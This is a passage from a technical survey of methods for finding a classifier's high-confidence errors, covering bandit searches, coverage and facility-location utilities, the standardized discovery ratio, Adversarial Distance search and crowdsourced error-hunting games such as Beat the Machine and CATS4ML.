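The budget was generous, too. A firm with a million confident predictions would have to label 200,000 of them to match it.

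### Wrong labels and too many groups

The bandit assumes that the oracle is always right. If the person labelling the photographs makes a mistake 10% of the time, the apparent error rate on the white dogs falls from 90% to 82%, and the rate on the light cats rises from 5% to 14%. The order of the groups is the same, so the search still goes mostly to the right groups, but it needs more labels to tell them apart. The errors it reports are also less reliable. Among the light cats, only about a third of them would be real.

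Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest having several people label each case. If three people label every photograph independently and the majority decides, the rate of wrong labels falls from 10% to 2.8%, but a budget of 16 labels then covers only five photographs. Extra labels help less if everyone finds the same photographs confusing. A group of blurred animal photographs could then have a high apparent error rate and keep being chosen for labeling.

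Having many groups is a more basic problem, because labeling one case from each can use up much of the budget. Even if some labels are left, the bonuses are then so large that the payoffs hardly matter. With 100 groups of ten cases, a group whose first three labels all revealed errors scores about 2.9, while a group whose only label showed a correct prediction scores about 3.0 and is labeled first. A searcher with this many groups would do better with a smaller bonus, or with a rule that uses labels from one group to learn about others.

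### Newer rules for adaptive search

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a rule that does not have to try every arm. They searched for failures of an AI agent based on GPT-4o in 70 airline customer-service scenarios, such as changing a flight. The agent could succeed in one trial of a scenario and fail in the next, so they treated each scenario as an arm with 6 to 17 recorded trials and drew from those trials without replacement.

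Their rule is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it draws a random failure rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then runs the scenario with the highest draw. A scenario with few trials has a wide range, so it will sometimes get a high draw and another trial, even without an explicit bonus for having few trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury added two kinds of prior information. They multiplied each draw by a score from 1 to 5 for how serious a failure would be. They also fitted a logistic regression to all the results so far to predict the failure rate of untried scenarios from features such as whether a payment is involved, and gave each prediction the weight of two extra trials.

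With 50 trials, too few to run every scenario once, the rule found failures whose total, weighted by seriousness, was 86% of the maximum possible. Spreading the trials evenly reached 25%. Most of the gain was possible without the regression, since Thompson sampling alone reached 82%, as did a simple rule that usually chose the scenario with the highest failure rate multiplied by seriousness. With 700 of the 824 recorded trials, all the adaptive rules reached almost 100%, and spreading the trials evenly reached 81%.

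These figures overstate what a search for confident errors could gain, because repeated failures of the same scenario all count here, whereas a classifier's error on a given photograph counts only once. The rule found about 44 failures in 50 trials, and they could all have come from a handful of scenarios.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can change the group it samples from after every label, whereas the groups of Lakkaraju and colleagues are fixed. Each time, the method retrains a set of small neural networks to predict how well the audited system does on each case. It draws the next case from the 5% of cases with the lowest predictions, if those predictions are below a target. Otherwise, it uses a UCB-style rule to draw from the half of the cases where performance could plausibly be worst.

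Zhou and colleagues also worked out when the labels from such a search are enough to conclude that a weak group exists. They treat each label as a bet against the claim that every sizeable group meets the target. Suppose the target is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is 63%. An error multiplies the auditor's stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, no matter how the auditor chooses cases or when the search stops. The auditor can therefore conclude that a weak group exists once the stake reaches that level, as it would if the first four labels were all errors.

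They tried this on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The search was not given the categories, yet it sampled the less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling was −0.84). In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 labels to show that the system was flawed. Auditors with a poor search strategy often passed a flawed system, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a system is sound unless the strategy was good.

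*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a UCB rule to divide test questions for language models between new topics and variations on questions the model has already failed. A program writes the questions during the search, so a promising area does not run out of cases the way a group of white dogs does.

*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different payoff. It starts with errors that a text classifier has made on generated examples and groups them by similarity. A bandit then chooses which groups to use for retraining. Its payoff is the improvement in the retrained model, minus penalties for forgetting and for the amount of data used, so a group with many errors has a low payoff if retraining on it doesn't help. On one standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 72.0%, though this reflects the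 whole procedure, including the generated examples.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* describes a way to learn the boundaries of a group. An annotator labels whether selected comments belong to the group, and a classifier learns to recognise the rest. Selecting the comments whose membership was most uncertain worked best. For one group, the classifier identified membership with 86% accuracy after 250 annotations out of a possible 12,504. A bandit algorithm used to find errors would instead sample where errors were expected.

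That preference makes the labels from a guided search unreliable for estimating the model's overall error rate. In the example with 16 labels, the model was wrong on 69% of the labelled photographs, compared with 39% of all 80. Zhou and colleagues warn that arbitrary adaptive sampling can't be used to test average performance. In simulations in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (2025), Thompson sampling's estimate of an average eventually stopped improving as more labels were added. A searcher who also wants to know how common confident errors are should reserve some of the labels for a random sample.

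## What a discovered error is worth, and whether guided search beats chance

Lakkaraju and colleagues valued every confident error equally, apart from the cost of the label, so ten errors on nearly identical photographs of a white dog count as much as ten errors of different kinds. Later researchers proposed other ways to value errors and designed new searches around them. When they compared these with the earlier searches, they also found reasons to doubt that the earlier ones find confident errors faster than random labelling.

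### Coverage instead of a count

Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors that the best bandit policy found in their photographs of cats and dogs. Most were of mackerel tabbies near a cage, which the model had labelled "dog". The first such photograph shows a weakness, but the next few add little. Bansal and Weld also objected that counting errors does not measure how much of a blind spot they reveal, and that it gives a freak error the same weight as one in a region where many cases fall.

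Their alternative measures how well the errors found so far cover the search set:

utility = sum over all cases x of [confidence in x × similarity of x to the nearest error found]

The similarity of two cases is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between their features and σ sets how quickly similarity fades as d grows. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The utility is zero until the searcher finds an error.

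For example, suppose that in the three groups of photographs from the previous section, two photographs have a similarity of 0.9 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are in different groups, and that all photographs in a group have the same confidence.

| Group | Photographs | Confidence | Error rate | Gain from the first error found | Gain from a second error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white dogs | 10 | 0.88 | 90% | 8.0 | 0.09 |
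| Mostly light cats | 40 | 0.98 | 5% | 35.4 | 0.10 |
| Mixed brown animals | 30 | 0.80 | 67% | 21.7 | 0.08 |

The first white dog adds 0.88 × (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 8.0, because it covers itself fully and the other nine photographs almost fully. A second white dog only raises its own coverage from 0.9 to 1. The most valuable single find in the table is an error among the light cats, even though the model is right about 38 of those 40 photographs. This is because the sum includes every case near an error, whether or not the model is wrong about it.

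Bansal and Weld proved that their utility function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, which means that an error never adds more utility to a set of finds than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. They also proved that finding the best possible set of errors is intractable. But with a submodular utility function, a greedy searcher who knows where all the errors are and always takes the one that adds the most utility is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

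A real searcher doesn't know where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld's greedy search multiplies each possible gain by an estimated chance that the model is wrong. The estimate starts at 1 minus the confidence. After each label, the search updates it for the whole group:

estimate = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the group) / (λ + labels taken from the group)

where λ sets how much weight the starting estimate keeps. In the example, the expected gains at the start are 0.2 × 21.7 = 4.3 for a brown animal, 0.12 × 8.0 = 1.0 for a white dog and 0.02 × 35.4 = 0.7 for a light cat. The search therefore begins with a brown animal. If that reveals an error and λ is 1, the estimate for the group rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but another error there would now add only 0.08. The search moves on to the white dogs, whereas a bandit would tend to stay.

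The 63% guarantee does not extend to this search, which can use any number of labels on correct predictions. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) studies a closely related problem, in which each further find of the same kind is also worth less. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of what the best strategy would achieve. The proof uses a small "secret set" of cases hidden among many others, and the chance that a fast algorithm comes across it shrinks as the number of cases grows. Real data may be easier to search, but only experiments can show how well a search does on them.

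### Two conflicting results

Bansal and Weld tested their search on their rebuilt versions of Lakkaraju and colleagues' four collections. They compared it with the bandit and with a greedy search that knew all the errors in advance:

| Collection | Average gain in coverage utility over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentiment | 43% | 59% |
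| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gains over the bandit are weak evidence that the new search is better, because the bandit wasn't designed for this measure. Its reward for a group doesn't fall as the errors there become more alike. Bansal and Weld acknowledge this, and they helped the bandit by letting it pick the case with the highest expected coverage gain within each group instead of a random one. It still did worse than labelling the least confident predictions first.

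Bansal and Weld's coverage search beat the simple rule, labelling the least confident predictions, on all four collections. Maurer and Bennette tested both on the data that Bansal and Weld had released, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each collection and allowing 100 labels per search. They found the opposite, with the simple rule giving a higher coverage utility on every collection.

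Maurer and Bennette used smaller search sets, more labels and a different image network than the other experiment did. Neither paper shows which difference mattered. In the 2019 version of their paper, Maurer and Bennette call the result surprising and offer a partial explanation. The models for the film sentences were most overconfident just above the threshold, where the simple rule begins. This doesn't explain the results for the book reviews or the photographs.

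The formula itself probably contributed, because low-confidence predictions contain more errors, and more errors usually cover more cases. The formula's confidence term does little to offset this, because it varies only between 0.65 and 1 and is the model's confidence in the covered cases, not in the discovered error. An error with a confidence score of 0.66 is therefore worth as much as one with a score of 0.99 in almost the same place.

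### Errors that the scores already predict

Maurer and Bennette also object to the threshold, since even a calibrated model makes errors above it. If a search finds 30 errors among 100 cases labelled with 70% confidence, all 30 are "unknown unknowns" by the usual definition, even though the scores already implied that many errors. Maurer and Bennette would rather find errors that occur more often than the scores imply, since an organisation can plan for errors at the expected rate.

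Their utility borrows from the facility location problem, in which a firm chooses sites for warehouses so that customers are never far from one:

utility = sum over the errors found of ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) − average distance from each case to the nearest error found

The first part is a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of cases a searcher has to label, on average, to find one error. If the model is calibrated, that number is 1 / (1 − c) for cases of confidence c, which is about three cases at 65%, ten at 90% and 100 at 99%. The corresponding rewards are 1.05, 2.3 and 4.6, so very rare errors are worth more, but not enough to make a search waste its budget on them. The second part is a penalty that encourages the search to find errors in different places. The confidence in this formula is that of the error itself, unlike in the coverage formula.

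The search picks the case with the highest value of

estimated chance of error × (reward + reduction in average distance)

and takes the chance from the logistic regression described earlier, which it refits after every label. As long as the scores look calibrated, the reward part still favours doubtful cases. The chance multiplied by the reward is 0.37 at 65% confidence, 0.23 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. But if the labels suggest that the model is wrong about a tenth of the cases it scores at 99%, the figure for those cases rises to 0.46, which is higher than a calibrated case can reach at any score.

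The effect of the penalty depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all the feature values by ten makes the distances ten times larger but leaves the rewards unchanged, so spread influences the search much more. Maurer and Bennette suggest weighting the two parts to suit the application, but they did not test different weights.

### The standardized discovery ratio

Each search now had its own utility, so Maurer and Bennette needed a common measure to compare them. They adapted one from medicine, where the standardized mortality ratio compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risk. The standardized discovery ratio is

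errors found / sum over the labelled cases of (1 − confidence)

Suppose a searcher labels 50 predictions, each made with 90% confidence. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.1 = 5. If the searcher finds 12, the ratio of found to expected errors is 12 / 5 = 2.4. A ratio of 1 means the model was wrong as often as its confidence scores implied.

A single ratio can be misleading when the expected number of errors is small. A calibrated model should make one error on average in 50 predictions at 98% confidence, but the chance of two or more, which gives a ratio of at least 2, is about 26%. By contrast, the chance of finding 12 or more errors in the example would be only about 0.3% if the scores were right. Averaging over many runs, as researchers do in experiments, makes the ratio more reliable, but a firm that runs only one search cannot do this.

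On both sets of film sentences, Maurer and Bennette found similar ratios for the bandit, the coverage search, their own search and labelling the least confident cases. Their own search usually had the highest ratio on the book reviews and the photographs. For the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times those of the bandit and labelling the least confident cases. In the 2019 version, however, labelling the least confident cases scored higher than their search on the search's own utility for both sets of film sentences.

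Neither Bansal and Weld nor Maurer and Bennette included random labelling in these comparisons, and a ratio of 1 can't stand in for it, because random labelling will also have a ratio above 1 if a model is overconfident everywhere. The ratio also depends on the scores of the cases chosen. Suppose a model is wrong about 35% of the cases it scores at 70% and about 10% of those it scores at 99%. Random labelling at the lower score finds 35 errors per 100 labels, a ratio of about 1.2. At the higher score it finds only 10, but the ratio is 10. A search could therefore get a high ratio just by choosing very confident cases, without learning what kinds of cases the model gets wrong.

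### Adversarial Distance search

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, proposed a search that ranks images before anyone labels them. It looks for predictions that are easier to overturn than their confidence suggests:

1. For each image in the search set, the method makes a heavily altered version that the model labels differently, for example by adding noise. It then moves this version back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the different label. The result is an image close to the original on which the model changes its mind.
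2. The method measures the remaining change as the average difference per pixel.
3. It fits a smooth curve through all the images to estimate how large a change is typical at each level of confidence.
4. It subtracts the typical change from the actual one. The oracle labels the images with the lowest results first.

Suppose that images labelled "cat" with 95% confidence typically need a change of 4 brightness levels per pixel to alter the label, but one such image, which actually shows a white dog, needs only 2.5. Its Adversarial Distance is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so it would be among the first images checked.

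This method searches for a change that flips the label and compares it with the change needed for equally confident images. The stability test by Kalita and Singh instead used a few fixed changes, such as a slight rotation, which revealed almost nothing about confident predictions. The search method works on a black-box model and needs no true labels for the ranking, but it has to run the model many times on altered copies of every image, which could be expensive if a service charges per prediction.

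Bennette and colleagues attribute the method's results to conflicting evidence within the image. A network may rely on a feature that predicted the label well in training but has little to do with what a person would look for, and earlier research had found such features easy to disrupt. In a photograph of a white dog, the light coat supports "cat" while the nose and muzzle support "dog", so a small disturbance to the evidence from the coat may be enough to change the label. In one of their examples, a network labelled a dog "cat", apparently because of a light-coloured hand in the picture. After a slight change to the pixels, it returned "dog", and the dark nose was now the region that mattered most. Because the examples are a few chosen pictures, they illustrate the explanation without testing it.

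### A comparison with random labelling

The 2020 experiment did include random labelling, alongside the bandit, the coverage search and labelling the least confident cases. Maurer and Bennette's facility-location search was not part of it. Bennette and colleagues used three collections of images, with a different source of error in each:

| Collection | Source of error | Critical class | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on test data |
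|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in the training data | "Cat" | 81% | 81% |
| Faces | Training in colour, testing in black and white | "Male" | 98% | 81% |
| Footwear | Three times as much training as the network needed | "Not shoe" | 98% | 94% |

They first recalibrated each network by temperature scaling, so that general overconfidence would not be mistaken for a blind spot. They then ran every search 1,000 times, each time with 50 labels and a random set of 2,000 test images.

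The bandit, the coverage search and the simple rule all had average ratios near 1 on the cats and dogs and on the footwear, as did random labelling. Their ratios were nearly 2 on the faces, but this required no skill because the network was so overconfident on black-and-white pictures. Adversarial Distance search had the highest ratio on all three collections. Its ratio on the cats and dogs reached about 4 after 20 labels and was still above 2 after 50, a decline one would expect from a search that takes the most promising images first.

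The ranking by number of errors is different, with the coverage search and the simple rule finding the most because they labelled images the model was less confident about. Adversarial Distance search chose images from about the same confidence range as random labelling did, but found more errors among them. This comparison is more convincing than the ratio alone, since a preference for very confident images can't explain the difference.

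The first six errors it found among the cats and dogs were all dogs labelled "cat", with light fur or on a light background. A real network had made the kind of error described in the thought experiment about the white dog. A tool that marks the parts of an image that most influence the label marked light-coloured areas in the pictures where it marked anything.

### What the comparison says about the older searches

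Judged by their ratios, the older searches did little or no better than chance on any of the three collections. The cat and dog images were a hard test, though. The training data lacked black cats, so the expected errors were black cats labelled "dog", but the searches covered only images the network had labelled "cat". On those images the network was close to calibrated overall, which gives little help to a method that relies on groups with high error rates. Still, the images did include light-coloured dogs mislabelled as cats, and the older searches found them at no more than the expected rate.

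The poor results may be partly due to the features. These experiments used compressed raw pixels to represent images, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues used features from a pretrained network. The experiments also used the bandit code that Bansal and Weld wrote and released, which groups cases by k-means instead of Descriptive Space Partitioning. The results are therefore evidence against the bandit with simple groups and crude features. The full 2016 method could do better, but none of these experiments tested it.

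Bennette and colleagues also used the experiment to question the need for a diversity reward. They measured spread as the average distance from each image in the search set to the nearest labelled image, and found that all the searches had similar spread. They concluded that no search was confined to one group of similar errors, as Bansal and Weld had feared. But the formula counts every labelled image, including those the model got right, so a search could sample widely and still find all its errors among caged tabbies. Addressing Bansal and Weld's concern would require measuring the spread of the errors themselves, preferably with features that capture what the pictures show.

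### A second round on other kinds of data

The image attack in the 2020 method does not work on tables of numbers. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, replaced it with one that does. They train a neural network to imitate the black-box model's confidence scores and use it to find which direction to move each case's values. They keep moving the values until the black-box model assigns a different label. The rest of the method is the same.

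They tested it on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, using three small datasets: sentences about films (each reduced to ten numbers), recordings of speech sounds, and measurements of yeast proteins. Each search ran 100 times on random sets of 250 cases, again with 50 labels. This time the tests included the facility-location search.

| Collection | Adversarial Distance | Facility location | Bandit, coverage and random |
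|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | Very near 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Speech sounds | Quickly reached about 2 | Slow start, then about 2 | About 1 or slightly above |
| Yeast proteins | Highest, but falling | Above 1 | Above 1 |

The film model had little or no overconfidence for the class under examination, so a ratio near 1 is reasonable there. On the speech sounds, the bandit and the coverage search again did about as well as random labelling. The facility-location search usually needed many labels to find its first error, but improved quickly once its regression had something to learn from. Bennette and colleagues suggest, but did not try, using Adversarial Distance to find the first errors and the regression to guide the search after that.

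The yeast result is harder to interpret. The yeast model was linear, and with two classes, both a linear model's confidence and the smallest change that flips its label depend only on its score. Every case should therefore lie on the fitted curve, and the ranking should reflect little more than inaccuracies in the curve and in the imitating network. The model was also very overconfident at high scores, so the search's ratio may have come from the scores of the cases it chose. Finally, the test set had only 490 cases and each run used 250 of them, so the 100 runs overlapped heavily.

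Maurer, Bennette and their colleagues ran all three sets of experiments to test their own methods, with some of the same people involved each time. This is normal for new methods, and they released their code, but the experiments are not independent replications. They created most of the mismatches on purpose, by removing a recognisable type of case from the training data or removing colour from the test images. The classifiers were small even for their time. The researchers used recorded labels instead of a human oracle, so the experiments did not include the mistakes or disagreements of real labellers. They also did not examine models trained to resist adversarial changes, although such training alters the quantity that Adversarial Distance measures.

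### Related tests in software engineering

Most of the later, larger tests come from software engineers, who study how to choose which inputs to label when testing a neural network. They usually count all errors, not only confident ones, and many of their methods need access to the network's internals or training data. Their experiments don't include the bandit or the coverage search, but are relevant to both objections to a simple count.

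In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods for finding errors on five datasets, with two types of network for each. Most of the methods rank cases by how uncertain the network's predictions are. When the researchers added cases that the networks got wrong with high confidence, the methods became 40% less effective on average. The researchers generated these cases with an algorithm, so they may differ from confident errors that occur naturally. Still, the result supports the view that methods for finding errors in general are poor at finding confident ones.

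One response is to combine doubt with a measure of how unusual a case is. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the network's internal description of each new case with those of its training examples. A case moves up the queue if another class lies almost as close as the predicted one, or if even the examples of the predicted class are far away. This method gave the best ordering in 14 of 18 tests against 23 other methods, and the second best in the other four. The second criterion can catch confident errors that the first would miss. Like the detectors of unusual inputs discussed earlier, it would probably miss a white dog if the network's internal descriptions of animals depend mainly on colour. The method also requires access to those descriptions, which a customer who rents a black-box model does not have.

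In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods of choosing which cases to label, counting the errors each method found and the clusters those errors formed. They treated each cluster as a separate fault. To check this, they retrained networks on the errors from one cluster, and accuracy improved far more on that cluster than on the others. In 22 classification tests, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels, the method that found the most errors averaged 105, while random labelling averaged about 16. That method compares a case's distance from training examples of its predicted class with its distance from those of other classes, so it needs the training data. Guided search can evidently beat chance by a wide margin when the searcher has that data.

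The method that found the most errors did not always find the most kinds of error. It was in the top group by number of errors in 21 of the 22 tests, but by number of clusters in only 12. The published cluster counts should be treated with some caution, because for one malware detector they include methods with more clusters than errors. The contrast was clearest for four models that judge whether film reviews are positive. On one of them, the winning method found an average of 123 errors in two clusters, while random labelling found 21 errors in four. On the other three, the guided search also found far more errors, and random labelling found slightly more clusters.

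## People who search for errors that the data may not contain

The searches described so far choose cases from a fixed pool, so they cannot find a type of error that has no example in it. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 contains a form of hate speech that a filter always misses. A random pool of 10,000 pages has a 90% chance of containing no such page, and then no grouping, bandit or label budget will reveal the problem. The filter would still let through 10,000 of these pages in every billion. A pool is also collected in the past, so it can't include a form of abuse that appears later.

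People can get round this by bringing in cases from outside. They can find existing ones, for example by searching the web for pages they expect the filter to miss, or invent new ones, for example by rewriting a film review. Existing cases show that the error can happen on real material, while invented ones can cover combinations that nobody has recorded but may be unlike anything the model receives in use. Both methods are limited by what people can think of. Few would think of testing an animal classifier on a dog next to a light-coloured hand, which apparently caused one of the errors in the previous section, though a pool can include such a case by luck.

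### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues built Beat the Machine, a system that paid people to find a classifier's errors, much as firms pay friendly hackers to break into their computers. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained. The first design paid one cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had mislabelled.

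This didn't work well, because players waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a judge's decision and couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers therefore made the classifier label each page immediately. If a player thought the label was wrong, they could submit the page and receive provisional points, which turned into money once a judge agreed.

The faster version had two new problems. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because these are much easier to find than hateful pages that it labels harmless. Some players also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, one for finding hateful pages labelled harmless and the other for finding harmless pages labelled hateful. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier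 clearly flagged, so players gained nothing by disputing those labels.

The last change was to the pay, because a flat bonus rewards finding a slight error as much as finding one the classifier makes with full confidence. In the final design, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, reaching the full 50 cents at close to 100%. Players also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful.

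### What the players found

Attenberg and colleagues tested the system on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with stratified random sampling, a standard check that divides the range of scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. Doubtful pages, which are more often mislabelled, therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of the web. For adult content, 16% of the sampled pages were errors, compared with over 25% of the players' submissions. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

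The stronger evidence that the players did better is how confident the classifier was in its errors. The percentages alone don't show it, because a sample with more doubtful pages would also have contained more errors. Most errors in the sample were close to the boundary between the two labels, but a quarter of those that players found were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. At 27 errors per 100 submissions, that is about seven such pages per 100, whereas by the calculation given earlier, a random search would have to go through about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter had missed.

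A higher share of errors may also make the judges more reliable. In two studies reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more of the positive cases when these were rare. Taking a majority vote can make this worse. If each person recognises a hateful page with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

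which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.35. Someone looking for one hateful page among thousands of harmless ones is more likely to be in this position than a judge who sees an error in every fourth submission.

Developers can do little with a collection of one-off errors, so Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. They trained a new classifier only on errors the players had found, to tell pages wrongly labelled harmless from pages wrongly flagged, and tested it on other errors the players had found. It did fairly well, and better than a classifier trained in the same way on the random sample. Each classifier did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the players had found different types of error from those in the random sample.

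This test is weaker than it looks because the true label of an error is always the opposite of the one the original classifier gave. A new classifier could therefore do well by imitating the old one and reversing its labels, even if the errors had nothing else in common. This would be easiest for pages with extreme scores, like many of those the players found. The poor results on the other set of pages count somewhat against this explanation. A better test would be whether the new classifier could tell the missed pages from pages that the old one had rightly labelled harmless.

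As with other guided searches, the 27% is not an estimate of how often the hate-speech classifier fails in use. Players chose what to look for, and they saw the classifier's label before submitting a page, so they could leave out pages it had labeled correctly. More experienced or better-paid players would probably achieve a higher rate against the same classifier.

### Contradicting the model's rules

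Players of Beat the Machine get no hint about where to look. Vandenhof and Law designed Contradict the Machine to give them one. Their method first learns a set of short rules that approximate when the model assigns the critical class with high confidence. If the critical class is "positive" for film reviews, a rule might be that the review contains "best" and does not contain "bad". The method then shows a worker one of these rules, together with a review from the pool that fits it. The worker has three options:

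- If the review is really negative, the model has made a confident error, and the worker reports it.
- If the review is positive, the worker tries to make it negative without breaking the rule. For example, "The best part was the acting" could become "The best part was the closing credits".
- If the worker can't find a way to do this, they reject the review.

A bandit algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose which rule to show next. For each rule, it tracks how often workers give up, how likely a review from the pool is to be an error already, and how likely a rewritten review is to receive the critical label with high confidence. Each error found earns a reward of 1, minus a fixed amount for the worker's action.

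Vandenhof and Law tested the method with Mechanical Turk workers on 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 food reviews and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. The models were logistic regressions that used only which words a text contained. To ensure there were enough errors to find, Vandenhof and Law removed a cluster of similar texts from each training set. Compared with the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues, their method achieved 67.5% more utility on the film reviews, 32.1% more on the food reviews and 68.5% more on the text messages. Errors already in the pool and errors written by workers each made up a substantial part of the total.

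The comparison put the older bandit at a disadvantage, because it can only find errors that are already in the pool, while a worker can rewrite a review until a correct prediction becomes an error. The models were also easy to fool for anyone who knew which words to keep. A rewritten review also counts as much as a real one, even if no real reviewer would write anything like it.

In this test, choosing the rules at random did about as well as using the bandit. Showing workers a rule helped a lot on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. The model had not given the critical label with high confidence to about four in ten of the film reviews that fitted a rule, so a worker could contradict a rule without contradicting the model.

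### What a model uses and what it should use

People can also start from errors that someone has already found. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) proposes identifying the pattern behind a set of confident errors and using it to detect more. For instance, someone who saw three white dogs labelled "cat" would probably notice their colour and look for other white dogs.

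A pattern of this kind describes the pictures, but not what the model did with them. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, studied both for models that recognise indoor scenes. In one of their examples, a model labels a kitchen "conference room". It has relied on a chair and the ceiling, and missed the microwave, oven, counter and sink. The method uses two tasks, done by different workers, to find such gaps:

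- **What the model should know.** Workers see a picture and a list of the objects and relations that a program has detected in it. They correct the list, since the program gets only about a third of the objects right, and rate how relevant each item is to recognising the room. They then choose the smallest set of items that would be enough to identify it.
- **What the model really knows.** Workers see the same picture with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the model's label. They draw boxes around the highlighted objects, name them and rate their relevance.

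The method divides the pictures into groups and chooses one from each for the workers. Comparing the answers gives a short description of the error, such as a kitchen labelled "conference room" because the model missed the oven. The method then reports the other confident predictions in that picture's group as probable errors with the same cause.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted most of the errors they searched for. To create a misleading object, they left out training pictures that showed people, except those of kindergartens, so that the model would associate people with kindergartens. To create a missing object, they left out training pictures of kitchens with ovens. Workers then annotated 300 pictures from each of two collections, about 3% of the test pictures in Places and 9% of those in MIT67. The table shows the results for one of the two networks tested. The F1 score combines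 precision (the share of reported errors that were real) with recall (the share of real errors that the method reported), and a perfect score is 1.

| Collection | Type of planted error | F1 score of the bandit | F1 score of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Misleading object | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Places | Missing object | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| MIT67 | Misleading object | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| MIT67 | Missing object | 0.42 | 0.52 |

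Across both networks, the new method scored 31% higher on average than the bandit from Lakkaraju and colleagues. The gain was small for missing objects in Places, where the bandit found more of the real errors but also reported more false ones.

The workers contributed only part of this gain. The two human tasks together improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over the same system without them. Asking workers what the model should know added only 5% to each over the heat-map task alone, although it helped more when the budget was small.

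The method also described some errors nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms labelled "bathroom" because they contained a sink and a counter. Heat maps normally require access to the network's internals, so the method doesn't suit a black-box model. It also still takes its pictures from a pool, but its descriptions are useful outside the pool, because someone who knows that a model overlooks ovens can look for kitchens that have little besides an oven to identify them.

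### A public contest

Aroyo and Paritosh announced a contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) in 2021. Participants looked for mistakes in Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures in which a machine had assigned most of the labels and people had checked only a few. The organisers wanted ordinary pictures rather than ones altered to trick a model, because ordinary pictures better reflect how models fail in daily use. Participants earned points for a picture and a label if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. One picture showed a pile of ring-shaped bread that people called bagels and the models labelled doughnuts. It could earn points twice, because the models missed the correct label and also applied a wrong one.

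Open Images is also a fixed pool, but it is far too large to label in full. Participants could look directly for the kinds of pictures they expected models to get wrong, instead of relying on an algorithm to select images.

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) analysed 10,668 different pairs of picture and label that ten people had submitted, using 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "athlete". Raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether each label was right. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached a two-thirds majority. Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, all six models tested were right on 27% and all six were wrong on 11% (710 pairs).

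A second round of raters chose reasons for the errors, and could give more than one. For the 710 pairs that every model got wrong, the most common were:

- the picture resembled the label, as a bat resembles a bird (55%)
- the picture showed the object in an unusual way (33%)
- the background was misleading (30%).

One would expect training-data mismatch to cause errors on unusual depictions and misleading backgrounds. But the analysis counted wrong labels regardless of confidence, so some of the 710 may not be confident errors. All six models were also variants of one design, so it is less surprising that they shared so many mistakes.

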